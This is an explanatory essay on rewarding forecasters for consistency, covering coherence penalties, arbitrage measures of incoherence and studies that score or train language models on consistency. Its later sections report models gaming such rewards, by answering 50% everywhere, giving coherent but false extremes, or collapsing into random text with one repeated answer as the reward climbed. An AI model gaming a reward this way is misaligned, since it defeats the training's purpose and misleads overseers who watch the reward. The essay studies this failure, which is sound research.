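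The penalty can distort coherent forecasts, though, if the principal imposes the wrong condition. Suppose she asks for the chances of the two main candidates and forgets that an outsider is also running. The forecaster believes 55% and 40%, which coherently leaves 5% for the outsider. If she penalises him, with w = 1, when the two numbers don't add up to 100%, he does best to report about 56.7% and 41.7% instead of his honest beliefs.

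She must also ask the questions at the same time. Say that on Monday he gives the candidate a 60% chance of winning. Bad news comes out, and on Thursday she asks him for the chance of defeat, which he now thinks is 50%. If she checks his answer against Monday's forecast, again with w = 1, his best report is 45%. The penalty treats his change of mind as a contradiction and rewards him for reporting only half of it.

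### When the beliefs contradict each other

People often hold incoherent beliefs without noticing. Imagine a forecaster who thinks the candidate has a 70% chance of winning but who, if the principal asks him about defeat, thinks of her weaknesses and says 50%. If he works out his expected loss on each question from his belief about that question, he will choose *p* and *q* to minimise

(p − 0.7)² + (q − 0.5)² + w(p + q − 1)²

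The solution lowers both numbers by 0.2w/(1 + 2w). Without a penalty he reports 70% and 50%. With w = 1 he reports about 63.3% and 43.3%, which still add up to more than 100%. With w = 10 he reports about 60.5% and 40.5%, and as w grows further his reports approach 60% and 40%.

So the penalty makes him misreport his beliefs, but the forecasts he reports are more accurate. Reporting 60% and 40% lowers his loss from 0.34 to 0.32 if the candidate wins, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if she loses. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes the same effect in real judgments, where removing each judge's contradictions improved that judge's accuracy.

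But the principal didn't need the penalty for this. If he had told her 70% and 50%, she could have taken ten points off each number herself. Once he has made the adjustment for her, she can't tell whether his beliefs were inconsistent. He may have believed 60% and 40% all along, or he may have started from 90% and 70%, which a heavy penalty also turns into 60% and 40%.

This evidence is probably worth having. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed an experiment from *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, by Karvetski and colleagues (2013). Fifty-eight students gave probabilities for sets of related statements on 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Collins and colleagues adjusted each student's answers to the nearest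 coherent set, then averaged the adjusted answers, giving less weight to students whose answers had needed larger adjustments. In the best case, this cut the average error by 21.4% compared with weighting all students equally. Both averages used the adjusted answers, so the gain came entirely from knowing how incoherent each student had been.

The 21.4% should be discounted somewhat because it is the best result from many combinations of group size and weighting formula. Collins and colleagues also measured error by absolute distance, which favours certainty, and they note that their strongest weightings tended to pick out students who were both coherent and certain. Still, most of the combinations they tried did better than equal weights. Weighting also helped with actual forecasts. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang and colleagues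 (2011) used nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 American presidential election from some 16,000 judges. They found that repairing the estimates worked better when they weighted the judges by signs of credibility than when they used no weights.

The student experiment suggests why a penalty could make coherence a less useful sign of expertise. Half of the design put related statements next to each other, and the other half separated them with statements on all the other topics. Weighting by coherence worked better when the statements were far apart. A student who knows that it was Armstrong will answer 100%, 0% and 100% to the relevant statements wherever they appear. A student who is guessing can make his answers consistent only if he remembers or can see his earlier ones. Spacing therefore exposes guessers without affecting experts. Collins and colleagues conclude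 that a principal who wants to find the experts should let incoherence "flourish". Telling people that contradictions will be penalised suppresses it, because guessers will then keep notes of their answers.

A student's coherence on other topics predicted his accuracy much less well. In this task, at least, coherence seems to have been a sign of knowing the answer to a particular question rather than of general ability.

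The best argument for a penalty is that the forecaster may be able to repair his forecasts better than the principal can with a mechanical rule. If he had thought hard about the 70% and said 50% out of habit, he should keep the first number and change the second to 30%. The principal can't know this, so her rule adjusts both numbers equally. She could get both his original forecasts and his own repair without a penalty by recording his answers before showing him the contradiction and asking for a revised set.

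If she does the repair herself, the result depends on how she measures distance. Suppose he gives a win 99% and a defeat 51%. Minimising the squared distance lowers both numbers by the same amount, to 74% and 26%. Minimising the divergence associated with the logarithmic score gives about 91% and 9%, because it penalises moving away from near-certainty much more heavily. As Hess and Levine point out, this measure gives extreme estimates more weight. That helps if the forecaster says 99% only when he has good reason, but otherwise it does harm.

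### Questions that never resolve

So far, we have assumed that every question eventually gets an answer. Coherence matters most to a principal when some questions never do, because she has no other way to check the forecasts on those questions. But this is also when a strategic forecaster can most easily satisfy her with falsehoods.

Let P be the statement that the candidate will win next year, and let Q be the statement that the world will be warmer in 2100 than it is today. The principal scores the forecast of P, but she can't wait until 2100 to score the forecast of Q. The forecaster believes P is 60% likely and Q is 90% likely, and he treats them as independent. She asks him for the probabilities of P, Q, "P and Q", and "P or Q", and checks that the first two add up to the same total as the last two.

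| Statement | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 90% | 50% |
| P and Q | 54% | 30% |
| P or Q | 96% | 80% |

The honest numbers pass because both totals are 150%, and the false numbers pass because both are 110%. The forecaster's loss on P is the same in both cases, so he isn't penalised for lying. More checks wouldn't help, because an honest forecaster who believed that Q had a 50% chance would report exactly the same false numbers, and any test that rejected them would penalise him too.

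Honest reporting is still an optimal strategy here, but so are infinitely many dishonest ones. A forecaster who has studied the climate for years earns no more than one who says 50% to avoid the work. The payment also gives a forecaster no reason to resist if his employer would like a particular answer on Q.

Scoring the combined statements only when P settles them makes matters worse. Even though Q does not resolve, "P and Q" is false if the candidate loses, and "P or Q" is true if she wins. The principal would therefore score "P and Q" only when it is false, so the forecaster wants to give it 0%, and "P or Q" only when it is true, so he wants to give it 100%. He can do both and remain coherent by reporting Q at 40%, as though the world would be warmer in 2100 if and only if the candidate lost. This absurd report passes every check and has no loss on either combined statement, while the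 honest report has an expected Brier loss of about 0.12 on these two statements.

The principal can learn more about an unscored question when it is more closely related by logic to the scored ones. If Q is the negation of P, a forecaster who reports 60% for P because the principal scores it must report 40% for Q to avoid the penalty. The same is true whenever the scored questions determine the unscored answer by addition or subtraction. In an example from Hess and Levine, the chances of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the chance of rain, so a principal who scores rain and "warm and rainy" gets an honest number for "cold and rainy" without scoring it.

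Other links only restrict a forecast to a range. Suppose P is now the claim that a certain glacier will have vanished by 2030, and Q the claim that it will have vanished by 2100. P implies Q, so a forecaster who reports 60% for P can consistently report anything from 60% to 100% for Q. His true belief of 90% is in that range, but consistency gives him no reason to prefer it to the other numbers. The range can be much narrower. If the principal scores two events to which the forecaster gives 60% and 90%, his probability that both happen must lie between 50% and 60%, whether or not he thinks they are independent.

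These links can also distort forecasts on the questions she does score. Suppose the forecaster's employer wants to hear a 50% chance that the glacier will vanish by 2100. To say so without contradicting himself, the forecaster must also lower his forecast for 2030 from 60% to 50%. That adds only 0.01 to his expected Brier loss, so he'll do it if pleasing his employer is worth more to him than that. Without the coherence penalty, he would have lied only about 2100.

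A forecaster who knows nothing about the questions can pass consistency checks with a simple strategy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list ten checks on related questions and note that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes several of them (seven, by their definitions). He fails three, including the rule that the chance of P times the chance of Q given P must equal the chance of "P and Q", because half of a half is a quarter. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing a wide variety of checks is hard without a consistent model of the world, but that model doesn't have to be accurate. If the forecaster treats unrelated questions as tosses of separate fair coins, and reports 25% for "P and Q", 75% for "P or Q" and 50% for Q given P, he passes all ten.

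Some people give coherent but uninformative forecasts even when coherence isn't rewarded. In a second set of experiments that Collins and colleagues reanalysed, 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two species of turtle from background statistics. Weighting the estimates by coherence cut the error by up to 38.0%, but the strongest weightings did worse with groups of 100 than with groups of 25. Four participants had answered 50% every time, which made them perfectly coherent, and a larger group was more likely to include one of them, whose answers then received a great deal of weight. If four people in 2,858 could do this by accident or out of laziness, a principal who rewards coherence on unresolved questions should expect many more to do it.

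### Measuring a contradiction by the profit it offers

A principal who uses several kinds of check needs a common unit for contradictions. It isn't obvious whether two forecasts that should add up to 100% but add up to 110% are worse than two that make a landslide five points more likely than a win. Paleka and colleagues solve this with de Finetti's betting version of coherence, measuring contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee from the forecasts.

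If the forecaster traded unlimited tickets at fixed prices, a trader could make unlimited profit from any contradiction, however small, so the profit would not measure the contradiction's size. For example, if the forecaster priced an event at 50% and its negation at 60%, a trader could repeatedly sell the forecaster one ticket of each kind for a total of 1.10 and pay back 1. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from *f* to *p* gains ln p − ln f if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − f) if it does not. This gain is the trader's logarithmic score minus the forecaster's, and it may be negative in either case.

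The **arbitrage measure** of incoherence is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee himself on all the related questions together. He chooses the new prices that maximise his lowest total profit across the possible outcomes.

For an event with forecast *f* and its negation with forecast *g*, he moves the prices to *p* and 1 − *p*. His profit is 2 ln p − ln f − ln(1 − g) if the event happens and 2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − f) − ln g if it does not. Raising *p* increases one profit and reduces the other, so his worst case is best where the two are equal. Solving for that point gives a guaranteed profit of

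V(f, g) = −2 ln( √(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g) )

With forecasts of 50% and 60%, the square roots are about 0.447 and 0.548, and V is about 0.01. The trader gets this by moving the prices to about 45% and 55%. When the forecasts add up to 100%, the sum inside the logarithm is 1, so his guaranteed profit is zero. With forecasts of 50% and 51%, he can guarantee himself only about 0.0001.

The measure is closely related to the theorem of Predd and colleagues, since a trader with a guaranteed profit has found forecasts that score better than the original ones in every outcome. His best new prices are the nearest coherent forecast, with distance measured by the logarithmic score's divergence, and his guaranteed profit equals that distance. The theorem shows that he can guarantee at least this much. He can't guarantee more, because if the nearest coherent forecast gave the true probabilities, no prices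 could earn him more than this on average.

An arbitrage penalty is therefore zero for coherent reports and positive for all others, so a principal can add it to a strictly proper loss, with any weight, without giving a forecaster with coherent beliefs a reason to lie. It differs from (p + q − 1)² mainly in how it treats extreme forecasts. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to ten points less than 100%, and forecasts of 50% and 60% to ten points more, so the squared penalty is the same for both pairs. But the arbitrage value of the first pair is about 0.057, nearly six times that of the second. This seems right for many purposes, since the 89% forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the other forecast puts that chance at 1%.

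Like every other test of coherence, the measure misses forecasts that are consistent but wrong. The forecaster who said 50% for a warmer world in 2100, and adjusted his other numbers to match, offers the trader no guaranteed profit. A trader who knew the true chance was 90% would gladly buy at 50%, but he would be taking a risk and would have to wait until 2100 for his money.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed only when the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, so that noise, such as saying 48% one day and 50% the next, doesn't cause a failure. This threshold is sensible for a diagnostic test, but if a principal paid for each check passed, small contradictions would go unpenalised. A forecaster with a reason to exaggerate both sides of a question could report 50% for one and 59% for the other and still pass.

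## Language models scored and trained on consistency

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can learn to exploit a consistency reward without intending to. Developers often train a model by having it answer many questions, scoring the answers with a formula, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If answering 50% to every question scores well, training may produce a model that does this, as a strategic forecaster would, even if the model does not understand the formula. Training a model on a reward can therefore expose weaknesses that the reward's designer did not foresee.

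Nobody can check a forecast about 2035 until 2035, and testing a model on past events is unreliable if it may have read about them during training. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) therefore proposed judging models by whether their answers contradict each other. They were thinking mainly of future systems that outperform every human judge, because people might notice such a system's mistakes only when two of its answers conflict.

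In one test, two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, answered 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 versions. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but GPT-3.5-turbo's total was off by more than 20 points in 52.6% of cases, and GPT-4's in 10.9%. Both models did much worse on Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. GPT-4 violated it badly in 58.8% of cases. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the large discrepancies between reworded versions of the same question.

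Fluri and colleagues then used instructions as a simple substitute for training. They told the models to write out the opposite of each question and answer the two together. GPT-4's rate of large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each increase amounts to only five cases, so both may be due to chance. Still, the improvement on negation did not appear to spread to the other checks, which is a problem for a principal who can reward consistency only on the checks she thinks of.

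High accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. The same paper examines Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who is winning. But doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. For one version of the program, a search designed to find bad cases found up to nine times more large failures than random sampling.

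### Consistency as a sign of accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent models are also more accurate. They used questions that resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have seen the answers. Of these, 242 came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote another 1,000 from news articles.

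GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then turned these into sets of related questions for the ten checks. Some sets needed only one original question and its negation or a paraphrase. Others combined two questions, which can link unrelated topics, such as the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A model therefore rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 most relevant for each check. A model also rejected sets with faulty logic, such as those where the second question did not negate the first as intended. The forecasting models saw each question separately, so they could not compare their answers to make them consistent.

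The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Most models answered 500 sets of questions for each check. One measure of inconsistency was the trader's guaranteed profit, described in the previous section. The other, the "frequentist" measure, was the number of standard deviations between the model's forecasts and those of a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs.

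The table shows the correlation between each measure and the Brier loss. A positive number means that models with more contradictions were less accurate.

| Check | Site questions, profit | Site questions, frequentist | News questions, profit | News questions, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P × (Q given P) = "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
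| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| "P or Q" within its possible range | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The combined scores are all positive, but five of the 40 figures for single checks are negative. On the news questions, models that contradicted themselves more on negation were, if anything, slightly more accurate. A principal who chose a model by the negation check, the most obvious one, would have done no better than chance there, and perhaps worse.

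The top two checks in the table are also two of the three that a forecaster fails by answering 50% to every question, which may be part of why they work. A model can pass the negation check with vague answers, but to pass a check on conditional probabilities it has to take some account of how events are related.

Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few models and that better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. For comparison, they correlated the Brier loss with each model's error rate on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The correlation was 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions, both lower than the correlations for the combined consistency scores. So a principal may learn something from consistency that general ability would not show. But the exam measures ability only roughly, and several of the "forecasters" were the same model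 with different instructions, so they were not independent cases.

These correlations also come from models that nobody had trained to pass the checks, so the models are comparable to Falk and Zimmermann's control group. The correlations show how well consistency indicates accuracy before anyone rewards it.

Results for other models depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models scored extremely well on two measures of consistency, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. But *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures the arbitrage profit available from stock-market forecasts and finds that incoherence is common and often sizable. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compared outcomes within a single event. If the models saw those outcomes together, consistency would have been easier, as it was for the students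 in Collins and colleagues' experiment who saw related statements side by side.

A model's consistency can also depend on the language and format of the questions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, rarely contradicted itself when all the questions had the same format. But for 13% of statements, the probability it gave in a Russian yes-or-no format differed by more than 50 percentage points from the one it gave in an English true-or-false format.

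### Repairing the contradictions

If consistent models are more accurate, removing a model's contradictions might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that prompts a model with a question and some related ones, replaces the answers with the nearest coherent set, and returns the adjusted forecast for the original question. They ran it on GPT-4o-mini, and in some versions they fed the adjusted forecasts back through the program up to four times.

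The program made the model more consistent on the checks it targeted. The gain was largest for negation and smaller for paraphrases, and a version that targeted both improved both. But neither consistency on other checks nor accuracy reliably improved.

The theorem of Predd and colleagues says that the nearest coherent forecasts always have a lower total loss, but the loss on a single forecast can still rise. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the theorem and this result. In the earlier example, a repair moves forecasts of 70% for an event and 50% for its negation to about 60% and 40%. If the event happens, the Brier loss on the second forecast falls from 0.25 to about 0.16, but the loss on the first rises from 0.09 to about 0.16, and the program returns only the first. Repair helps with the original question only if the model's answers to the related questions contain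 useful information that its first answer lacked.

Even the targeted contradictions do not always disappear. For example, a model might give 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program averages neighbouring answers, so it returns about 55% for the original question and 65% for the first paraphrase.

Paleka and colleagues show that a forecaster can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. They take these results as a warning that a model trained on the consistency score could "Goodhart" it, meaning raise the score in ways that defeat its purpose.

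### Training a model to agree with itself

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested for this danger using mathematics problems instead of forecasts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, answered each problem 32 times. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common of the 32 and 0 otherwise. The training never used the correct answers. The method relies on the fact that a model's most common answer is right more often than a typical single answer.

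At first, the model's accuracy roughly doubled on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, at its best it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers. With the third and hardest set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance.

But on DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. When the researchers read the answers, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. A model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself, so it gets the highest possible reward. A similar collapse occurred on one of the easier sets when training ran longer.

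So agreement was correlated with correctness when training began, but training destroyed that correlation. A principal who watched only the reward would have thought the model was making its best progress just as it stopped solving problems.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, and 1% of DAPO was enough for this set. Another was to record the original model's most common answers before training and reward agreement with those, so that the model could not raise its reward by changing which answers counted as right. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also helped, perhaps because solving them was easier than learning to ignore them. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that training often collapses under methods in which a model supplies its own reward,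 and that separating the reward from the current model reduces this.

Dragonevskiy trained an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on coherence between probabilities, which is closer to forecasting. The probabilities were for statements about facts, such as capitals and the heights of mountains, or about invented people and objects. One version was trained only to answer factual questions correctly. Another was also penalized for contradictions between a statement and its negation or between two formats of the same question. The penalty equaled the profit a trader could guarantee from those contradictions.

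The penalty almost eliminated contradictions between statements and their negations. For statements that were not part of the training, the sum of the two probabilities typically missed 100% by less than one point, compared with 47 points before training and 66 in the version without the penalty. However, in two of the four training runs with the penalty, accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to the level of guessing. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of failure. In one, the model gave every statement 50%. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

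The first version of the reward did not score the statements in the coherence checks for accuracy. The previous section showed that a coherence penalty gives no protection against falsehoods in such statements. Dragonevskiy then added a Brier loss on them whenever their truth was known. In ten new runs, contradictions on negation stayed close to zero, and average accuracy on facts was 84.8%, against 83.2% without the coherence penalty. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard he had set in advance, and one of the other two narrowly missed it.

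The improvement may not be due entirely to the Brier loss, because the new runs also kept the best version of the model from each run, chosen using a separate set of test questions. The remedy was less reliable in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy on facts fell to 51% in one of four runs. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and nobody seems to have replicated the work yet. But the two failures are exactly the ones the theory predicts, and both emerged in training without anyone suggesting them to the model.

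### Training a model to be accurate

A principal could also reward accuracy alone and hope that consistency follows. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The reward did not include consistency. They then tested the model with Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency checks, using the questions that resolve by 2028.

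| Check | Trader's profit before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q" within its possible range | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| One event implies another | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| P × (Q given P) = "P and Q" | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| Average of all ten | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The average on the frequentist measure improved by only 4%. The paper's main text reports much larger improvements, 44% for arbitrage and 19% for the frequentist measure, but the smaller figures match the detailed results in its appendix. Those results show that accuracy training made the model slightly more consistent overall but clearly less consistent on negation. It also did little to improve consistency on the conditional check, which had tracked accuracy best among the earlier models. A principal who used consistency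 to measure this training's progress would have reached different conclusions depending on which check she chose.

Chandak and colleagues also found a weakness in rewarding accuracy with a proper score. For the open-ended questions, the model had to name an answer and give the probability that it was right. They first tried a version of the Brier score that gives zero to any answer the model assigns a probability of 0%. A model trained on this score alone answered about 40% of the questions with "Unknown" and almost no confidence.

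The score made honest probabilities optimal but gave the model little reason to look for an answer. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being right and it says so, its expected score is only 0.01. The researchers therefore added one point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on the stated probability, so honest probabilities are still optimal.

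In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) rewarded accuracy and consistency together. They started with forecasts by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that could search the web. For each question, another model wrote related questions, including its negation, a set of rival outcomes, and a chain of events in which each implied the next. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately and explained its reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read the whole set and revised the forecasts.

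The smaller model learned to minimise the sum of three penalties, weighted about equally: the Brier loss on the original questions, a penalty for contradictions, and a penalty for moving away from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The related questions had no recorded outcomes, so the model could have made its forecasts consistent by inventing numbers that fit. The third penalty discouraged this, but it also favoured forecasts between the model's own estimate and GPT-5.1's, so honest reporting was not optimal under the reward as a whole.

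On 1,587 new questions, the revisions reduced the Brier loss by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the three kinds of contradiction by 82 to 90%. They also reduced the loss by about 20% on the negated questions, whose answers follow from those to the original questions.

Comparisons with other methods suggest that consistency itself was not the main source of the improvement. Moving GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest coherent set removed every contradiction but reduced the Brier loss by only 2.8%. Having a language model with no special training reconcile the forecasts also removed every contradiction but increased the loss by 4.0%. Averaging ten separate forecasts for each question left about half of the contradictions but reduced the loss by 6.6%. The improvement from Yuan and colleagues' own model shrank from 9.3% to 2.7% when they withheld GPT-5.1's reasoning from it. The model needs that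 reasoning because a contradiction alone doesn't show which forecast to change.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several other examples of training that improved coherence, including work by Betz and Richardson in which models trained on their own output from artificial texts. The collapses show that improved coherence is little evidence of accuracy, so researchers need to measure accuracy separately.

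### How to recognise deliberate gaming

The collapsed models exploited their rewards, but there is no evidence that they did so deliberately. A person who games a consistency reward reports something other than what they believe. The mathematics model had stopped producing solutions at all, because the training had favoured whatever earned the reward, rather than working out the right answer and then writing down a wrong one.

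Models can take a scoring rule into account when they answer. Chandak and colleagues give an example of their model referring to the Brier score in its reasoning. That is harmless when the score rewards honesty. A model that reasoned in the same way about a consistency reward might repeat an old forecast even though its estimate had changed.

A researcher could test for this by adapting the experiment of Danz and colleagues, who told people the correct probability and watched whether they reported it. She could ask a model for the chance that a computer will draw a red ball, then reveal that the true chance is 70% and ask again. In some trials she would tell the model that she will score only its accuracy, and in others that she will reward it for staying close to its first answer. If the model reports 70% when scored on accuracy but repeats its first answer when rewarded for consistency,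 it is misreporting in response to the reward. Training could not explain the difference, because the same model answers in both cases.

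## Rewarding forecasts that change little over time

An honest forecaster cannot expect his next revision to go in a particular direction. Suppose he gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning, and she has a debate next week. He thinks the debate is equally likely to go well, which would raise his forecast to 80%, or badly, which would lower it to 20%. His expected forecast after the debate is therefore 50%, the same as today's. If he expected to say 60% next week, he would already have reason to say 60% now. Mathematicians call a sequence like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, a **martingale**.

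Honest forecasts have this property because a forecaster's belief today is the average of the beliefs he might hold tomorrow, weighted by the chance of each. His average expected revision is therefore zero, but any single revision can be large. The forecaster in the example expects no change on average, yet he knows he will move by 30 points. The possible moves also don't have to be symmetric. If he says 90% and has a nine-in-ten chance of rising to 95%, he must have a one-in-ten chance of falling to 45%. A principal who watches such a forecaster will mostly see small rises and occasionally a large fall, even if the forecaster never makes a mistake.

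Among Atanasov and colleagues' volunteers, small revisions came from good first forecasts. Paying a forecaster for small revisions cannot make his first forecasts good, because it can only change what he says when news arrives.

### Charging for revisions

Suppose the principal asks for one forecast before the debate and one after it, and adds up the two Brier losses. To encourage steadiness, she also adds a penalty of w(r₂ − r₁)², where r₁ and r₂ are the two reports and w is a weight she chooses. Let b₁ and b₂ be the forecaster's beliefs before and after the debate.

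After the debate, the first report is fixed, so he chooses r₂ to minimise (r₂ − b₂)² + w(r₂ − r₁)². The best choice is a weighted average of his new belief and his old report:

r₂ = (b₂ + w·r₁)/(1 + w)

This leaves him with an extra loss of (b₂ − r₁)² × w/(1 + w). Before the debate he doesn't know b₂, but he knows it will equal b₁ on average. The expected value of (b₂ − r₁)² is therefore the variance of b₂, which he can't control, plus (b₁ − r₁)². Both this and his expected Brier loss on the first forecast are smallest when r₁ = b₁. So he reports his honest belief, b₁, before the debate and (b₂ + w·b₁)/(1 + w) after it. If his belief rises from 50% to 80% and w = 1, he reports 50% and then 65%.

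When more forecasts remain, he moves his report toward his belief faster, because a larger move now leaves smaller corrections for later. If w = 1 and many weekly forecasts remain, he closes about 62% of the gap between his last report and his belief each week. If a single piece of news raises his belief from 50% to 80%, he reports about 69%, then 76%, then 78%. His reports are no longer a martingale, because anyone who sees the first rise can predict the second.

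If the principal knows that he responds to the penalty in exactly this way, she can work backwards from 50% and 65% to his belief of 80%. But then the penalty has gained her nothing, and if he is in fact honest, she will mistake a true belief of 65% for one of 80%.

Other penalties destroy information that she can't recover. If the penalty is w|r₂ − r₁|, each point of movement adds the same amount to it, but the first few points of a correction improve his accuracy more than the last few. So he stops w/2 short of his new belief, or doesn't move at all if his belief has changed by less than w/2. If the penalty is instead a fixed amount for any change in his report, he ignores small changes in his belief and reports large ones in full.

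| Penalty for revising | Report if his belief goes from 50% to 55% | Report if it goes from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 80% |
| Squared change (w = 1) | 52.5% | 65% |
| 0.2 times the size of the change | 50% | 70% |
| Flat fee of 0.01 | 50% | 80% |

Under the third penalty, a forecaster who stays at 50% may believe anything from 40% to 60%. This penalty can also distort the first report when the possible rise and fall in belief differ in size and likelihood. For example, suppose a forecaster believes 90% and will probably rise to 95% but may fall to 45%. With w = 0.2, he does best to start at about 92%, because his belief will probably rise and he wants to avoid revising his report.

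### How much movement is right

A principal could ask for the right amount of movement rather than as little as possible. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that if a forecaster updates his beliefs correctly, his expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in his uncertainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in his probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

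Since the expected value of b₂ is b₁, the expected value of (b₂ − b₁)² is the expected value of b₂² minus b₁². The expected fall in uncertainty is (b₁ − b₁²) minus the expected value of (b₂ − b₂²). Here b₁ and the expected value of b₂ cancel, so the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected value of (b₂ − b₁)².

In the debate example, the forecaster moves by 0.3, and the square of that, 0.09, equals the fall in his uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16. A 2019 version of Augenblick and Rabin's paper gives an example with two fair coins tossed in turn. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial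 uncertainty.

The equality also shows how much of the benefit of learning a revision penalty removes. A forecaster's uncertainty, p(1 − p), is the Brier loss he expects when he reports honestly, so news lowers his expected loss by exactly his expected squared movement. If the principal penalizes squared movement with w = 1 and he reports honestly, the penalty cancels the whole benefit of having watched the debate. If he shades his report to 65%, he keeps half the benefit, and in general shading lets him keep a share of 1/(1 + w). Someone who knows nothing and says 50% both times incurs no penalty. The principal has therefore narrowed the gap between the informed forecaster and the ignorant one, and given both less reason to follow the news.

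The equality can be used to test whether people change their minds too much or too little. Suppose a forecaster goes from 35% to 54%, 78% and then 44%. Her squared changes add up to about 0.21, but she ends slightly less certain than she started. One such sequence could be bad luck. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, for someone who starts at 50%, total movement above 2.69 on one question, or about thirty swings of 30 points each, would be enough to reject correct updating with 95% confidence. No single sequence can show that a forecaster moves too little, since an honest forecaster may have had little news.

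With several questions, the principal can average the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction. Augenblick and Rabin advise using this simpler test only when the total movement is at least 3. An honest forecaster who starts at 50% moves by 0.25 on average by the time a question resolves, so the principal would need about a dozen such questions. With enough questions, she could detect the effect of her own revision penalty. For example, a forecaster who reports 50%, then 65% when he believes 80%, and then the outcome has an expected movement of 0.205, which is less than the uncertainty reduction of 0.25.

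But the test doesn't detect ignorance. A forecaster who says 50% until the result is known moves by 0.5, whose square is 0.25, and his uncertainty also falls by 0.25, so he passes exactly on every question, whatever the result. Any single move away from 50% also passes, because its square always equals the fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a set of forecasts that all went from 50% to 75% would pass, although the direction of every revision would be predictable. A forecaster can also pass with numbers other than 50%. If 20% of some class of events happen, a forecaster who gives each of them 20% until it resolves passes on average without knowing anything about the individual events.

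Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, from the same tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. This excess movement doesn't necessarily justify a mild revision penalty, because Atanasov and colleagues found that enlarging the revisions made the forecasts slightly more accurate.

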